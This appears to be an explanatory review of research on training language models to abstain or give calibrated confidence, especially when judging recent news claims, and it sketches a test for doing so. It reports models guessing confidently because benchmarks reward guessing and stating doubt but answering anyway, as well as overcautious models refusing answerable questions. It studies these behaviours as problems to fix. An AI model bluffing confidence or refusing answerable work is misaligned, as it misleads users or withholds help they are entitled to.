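Ordinary training pushes models away from hedging, but researchers have trained models to say "I don't know" more often, or to state how sure they are, with little loss of accuracy. They did this with encyclopedia questions, logic puzzles and maths problems, not current news.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only raise the score, so developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are teaching it to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Kalai's birthday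 and told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates.

Search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing is still rewarded whenever a search fails to settle the question. The expected reward is especially high when a user asks whether something happened, since a blind "yes" or "no" may be right half the time.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If t is 0.8, a wrong answer loses 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 points. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 and should abstain. The standard case in the previous section has the same 4-to-1 ratio. The penalty there was 10 for a wrong verdict and 2 for a hedge, so a right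 verdict was 2 better than hedging and a wrong one was 8 worse.

For yes-or-no claims, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be more than 1 point. A model can always choose the more likely answer, which has at least a 50% chance of being right, so otherwise it would never gain by abstaining.

However, announcing the penalty may not change a model's behaviour. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At 100 points per error, a model that is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points a question, whereas abstaining every time would score 0.

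### The model that never commits

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for errors, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it made no mistakes but was useless because it abstained on everything.

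The results on competition maths problems were less extreme. A penalty of 1 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while its right answers fell by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when the reward for abstaining changes instead of the penalty.

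Each of these models has one level of caution built in. A chatbot needs several, because wrongly denying an evacuation order is much worse than wrongly denying a footballer's transfer. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did worse than the models trained for one penalty each.

### Rewarding an honest probability

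A model that abstains on everything between a confident "yes" and a confident "no" can't tell a user that a claim is probably false. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

The squared part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for bad forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

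A model gains nothing under this reward by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating a confidence of zero, since this earns exactly 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, honestly stating p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. That is never below 0 and rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and an honest confidence. Some other penalties lack this property. With the logarithmic score, an honest 50% answer earns about −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

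Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs and left irrelevant ones in place, so the model had to learn to be less confident when evidence was missing. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward.

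A model can have low calibration error without giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by assigning 62% confidence to every answer. Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.69 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is still modest, though better than the 0.50 from ordinary training.

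This kind of reward would suit news claims well. In the earlier example, an empty search leaves a 42% chance that a head of state has died after one hour, and 11% after two days. If the model states its probability that the claim is true and is penalized by the Brier score, the average penalty after one hour is 0.42 for a flat denial and 0.24 for an answer of 42%. After two days, it is 0.11 for a flat denial and 0.10 for an answer of 11%. Training would therefore discourage flat denials mostly in the first hours, when they do the most harm. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

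### Teaching a model to check dates

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* trains models to answer as if from an earlier date, using critiques instead of rewards. For example, a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 shouldn't mention that Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a question, a date and a candidate answer. It explained whether the answer relied on anything people learned only after the date, then gave a verdict. The researchers then trained two Qwen models to write the same critiques. They set the date 1, 14 and 30 days before each event and varied the wording and position of the instruction, which gave 12 versions of each question. In the final test, the models answered without writing a critique first.

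| Model | Answers that revealed the later outcome |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on model answers | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on critiques | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on critiques | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, untrained | 20.5% |

A model that refused every question would score 0% on this measure. But when the models wrote longer, encyclopedia-style answers, critique training raised the smaller one's accuracy from 62% to 66%, so it was still saying useful things. The dates in the critiques also mattered. With the dated critiques, 14% of the claims in these longer answers came from after the date, compared with 22% when ordinary fact-checking replaced the critiques, which was about the same as without training.

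The test is close to the reverse of judging recent news. A chatbot asked about this morning has no training data on it and has to take account of new reports, whereas the models in this test have to ignore later events that their training data covers. Success on it also doesn't prove that a model treats the stated date as the present, since training on shifted years mostly failed to change the year implied by the models' verb tenses.

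The training format could still be useful. A developer could give the critic a claim, the time of the alleged event and a log of the searches, then ask whether the evidence justifies a "no". The verdict on an empty search would then depend on whether the event was ten minutes or two days old.

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain on unanswerable questions about past periods, with a source text supplied. One example asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, although she had divorced in 1965. Fine-tuning a small model on examples alone made it overconfident. Reinforcement learning improved its recognition of unanswerable questions by 20% compared with fine-tuning, but Zhou and colleagues found similar risks with this method.

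The reward may be part of the cause, because it can favour guessing even when the guess is probably wrong. A right answer earned up to 2 points, and "No Answer" earned 1 if the question was unanswerable and 0 if it was answerable. A wrong answer to an answerable question earned partial credit for any wording it shared with the right one, and any answer to an unanswerable question earned 0. If a question is 60% likely to be unanswerable and the model's best guess is 40% likely to be right, guessing earns up to 0.8 points on average and abstaining earns 0.6.

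### Teaching search agents when to stop

Training a search agent only to find right answers can make it less likely to admit failure. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained this way. With the training, accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 19% to 4%.

Their method, BAPO, tries to reward only justified abstentions:

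1. The agent attempts each question eight times, searching as it goes.
2. If any attempt is right, "I don't know" earns nothing. If none is right, each "I don't know" earns 0.5.
3. Early in training this reward is mostly off, so that the agent first learns to search. It comes on fully once accuracy stops improving.
4. Even then, the reward stays off for questions where the eight attempts gave many different answers, since the agent is still exploring those.

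The researchers trained on 5,000 questions that require facts from several pages. The table shows averages across four test sets for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Reward | Right, out of all questions | Right, when it answered | Said "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Also 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| BAPO without steps 3 and 4 | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
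| BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |

With a fixed reward, the agent declined to answer more than half of the questions. BAPO made the answers more reliable while keeping nearly all of the accuracy. About a quarter of its refusals were probably unnecessary, because the model trained only for right answers solved those questions in at least one of five attempts.

BAPO would need changes to work on true-or-false claims. If eight attempts guess "yes" or "no" at random, at least one will be right 99.6% of the time, so the reward for "I don't know" would almost never apply. A developer could instead reward abstention according to the evidence, for example when the search index was too old to contain a report.

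An agent can also follow a fixed procedure for deciding when it has enough evidence. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes one called CERTIFY, which lists the facts a question requires and searches for each one. It answers only if it finds them all, and otherwise names what is missing. When Zhang and Sun deleted a necessary fact from the collection, CERTIFY correctly named it in 87.6% of the cases that could be checked. Naming the missing fact is more useful than saying "I don't know", because it tells the user what to look for. But CERTIFY treats missing evidence only as a reason to abstain, so it could never conclude from a lack of death reports that a famous singer is almost certainly alive.

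None of these studies tested its method on recent news. The BAPO experiments used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 for search, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce the noise and constant change of the live web. Damani and colleagues' test with missing paragraphs most resembles a search with a missing news report, but it didn't require the model to account for whether a report had had time to appear.

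### Does reasoning make models less willing to abstain?

Many recent models have had extra training to reason at length before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no good answer. It compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

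AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, a problem close to that of recent events. On these questions, more accurate models tended to abstain less often when they should have. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, though the researchers doubted that they fixed the underlying problem.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and results since then are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested whether models decline instructions a robot shouldn't carry out, found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, the older o4-mini's abstention on unanswerable questions fell only slightly, from 46.6% at low effort to 45.4% at high.

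Some of the newest models abstain too much. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Every model ran at high reasoning effort and could abstain. One version of each question had a wrong option in place of the right one. When the right answer was available, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

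Astra had the highest overall score, 54%, but a model that always abstained would have scored 50%. Some of Astra's caution may have been justified, because the models had no search tool and it may not have known the answers. Even so, we can tell little from a model's abstention rate unless we also know how much it changes with the evidence.

*EarthRecord* (2026) gave models tools for answering questions about satellite images. Most models abstained reliably when the evidence was insufficient. But on "recognition" questions, which were answerable, GPT-6 Sol abstained in 5% of runs, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol in 30%, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%, typically after three tool calls. Terra declined 28 of these questions on every attempt, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those 28 correctly every time. A news chatbot that stopped searching this early would tell users it couldn't confirm events that one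 more search would have found.

### A briefing on misinformation

Developers can also try to improve a model's judgement through its prompt. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tested this on real events from after a model's training cutoff. Without using search, GPT-4o-mini rated 240 false claims and 40 true ones for believability on a scale from 1 to 7, each time in the role of one of 50 simulated American adults.

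The full briefing described common persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. It also included a reminder that using such a tactic doesn't make a claim false.

| | No briefing | Full briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true claims | 4.03 | 4.69 |
| Average rating of false claims | 3.25 | 2.63 |
| Chance of rating a random true claim above a random false one | 68% | 81% |

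The model therefore became more doubtful of false claims but, on average, no more doubtful of true ones. The improvement was larger for claims it said it had no reliable basis to judge.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved only with the reminder. Without it, a description of the tactics lowered the model's average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower its rating of false claims. With the reminder, it too rated true claims higher and false ones lower. Telling a model only what misinformation looks like can therefore make it rate real news lower.

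The researchers didn't ask the model for verdicts, so the results don't show how many true claims it would have denied. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so differences in style may have made the two easier to tell apart. The briefing would probably help less with a plainly worded claim such as "the finance minister resigned this morning", which uses no persuasion tactics.

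In a separate experiment with 749 American adults, the same briefing didn't significantly improve people's average ability to tell true claims from false ones. It did help with claims about unfamiliar topics, and it left their belief in true claims almost unchanged.

### A test for recent events

A direct test would pair each real event that happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs with a false claim that is just as plausible and prominent. If a finance minister resigned in one country, the false claim might be that a similar country's finance minister resigned. Half of the claims would then be true, so a model couldn't score well by denying everything.

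The testers would save what a search tool could find 20 minutes, one hour, six hours, two days and two weeks after each event. Models word their queries differently, so the testers would need to save a large set of pages rather than one list of results, and record when each page became findable. A test search tool could then return only the pages findable at the chosen time, and the prompt would give that time as the present.

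The table shows how four imaginary systems would do on 100 true and 100 false claims if a search found a report of 26 of the true events after one hour and 87 after two days, as in the head-of-state example. The search would also find a hoax supporting two of the false claims both times. The last two systems affirm a claim when they find a report. A right verdict scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong verdict scores −4.

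| System | Time since event | True claims denied | False claims affirmed | Abstentions | Accuracy | Score per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always denies | Either | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | −1.50 |
| Always abstains | Either | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Denies if it finds nothing | 1 hour | 74% | 2% | 0% | 62% | −0.90 |
| Denies if it finds nothing | 2 days | 13% | 2% | 0% | 92.5% | 0.63 |
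| Abstains if it finds nothing early on, denies later | 1 hour | 0% | 2% | 86% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Abstains if it finds nothing early on, denies later | 2 days | 13% | 2% | 0% | 92.5% | 0.63 |

After one hour, the system that denies whatever it can't find is 62% accurate, although it denies three-quarters of the real events. The system that waits is 13% accurate and denies none of them. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the one that misleads more users, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

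Evaluations need to report each kind of mistake separately, because a single average can hide the trade-off that CROWN-QA's prompts produced. They also need to report how often a model abstains, since a model that neither confirmed nor denied anything would make no mistakes of either kind.

Testers should also ask the model for the probability that the event happened, which should fall as an empty search becomes more informative. They could estimate how far it should fall by using the saved pages to count how many real events a good search could have found at each delay.

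Existing tests each have some of the necessary parts:

| Test | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-QA | The same facts in complete and incomplete records | Recent news and claims of different ages |
| Suzgun and colleagues' BBC questions | Real news from the past day, with live search | Invented events and search results saved at different delays |
| Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic questions | Matched questions with separate scores for abstaining and answering wrongly | Search and any role for time |
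| Zhang and Sun's deleted facts | Matched questions with and without the evidence a search needs | Recent events and dates when evidence appeared |
| The temporal critique test | The same question at several dates | Events that the model doesn't know about |
| The misinformation briefing | True and false claims about events after the cutoff | Search, verdicts and equal numbers of true and false claims |

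Recording the search results would be the hardest part. Search companies don't publish when each page became findable, so the testers couldn't reconstruct the results later. They would have to start recording before they knew which events would matter. They would also have to recheck the false claims some weeks later, since a minister who seemed to be in office might already have resigned in private. The test would need new events for each generation of models, because newer models would have trained on news about the old ones.
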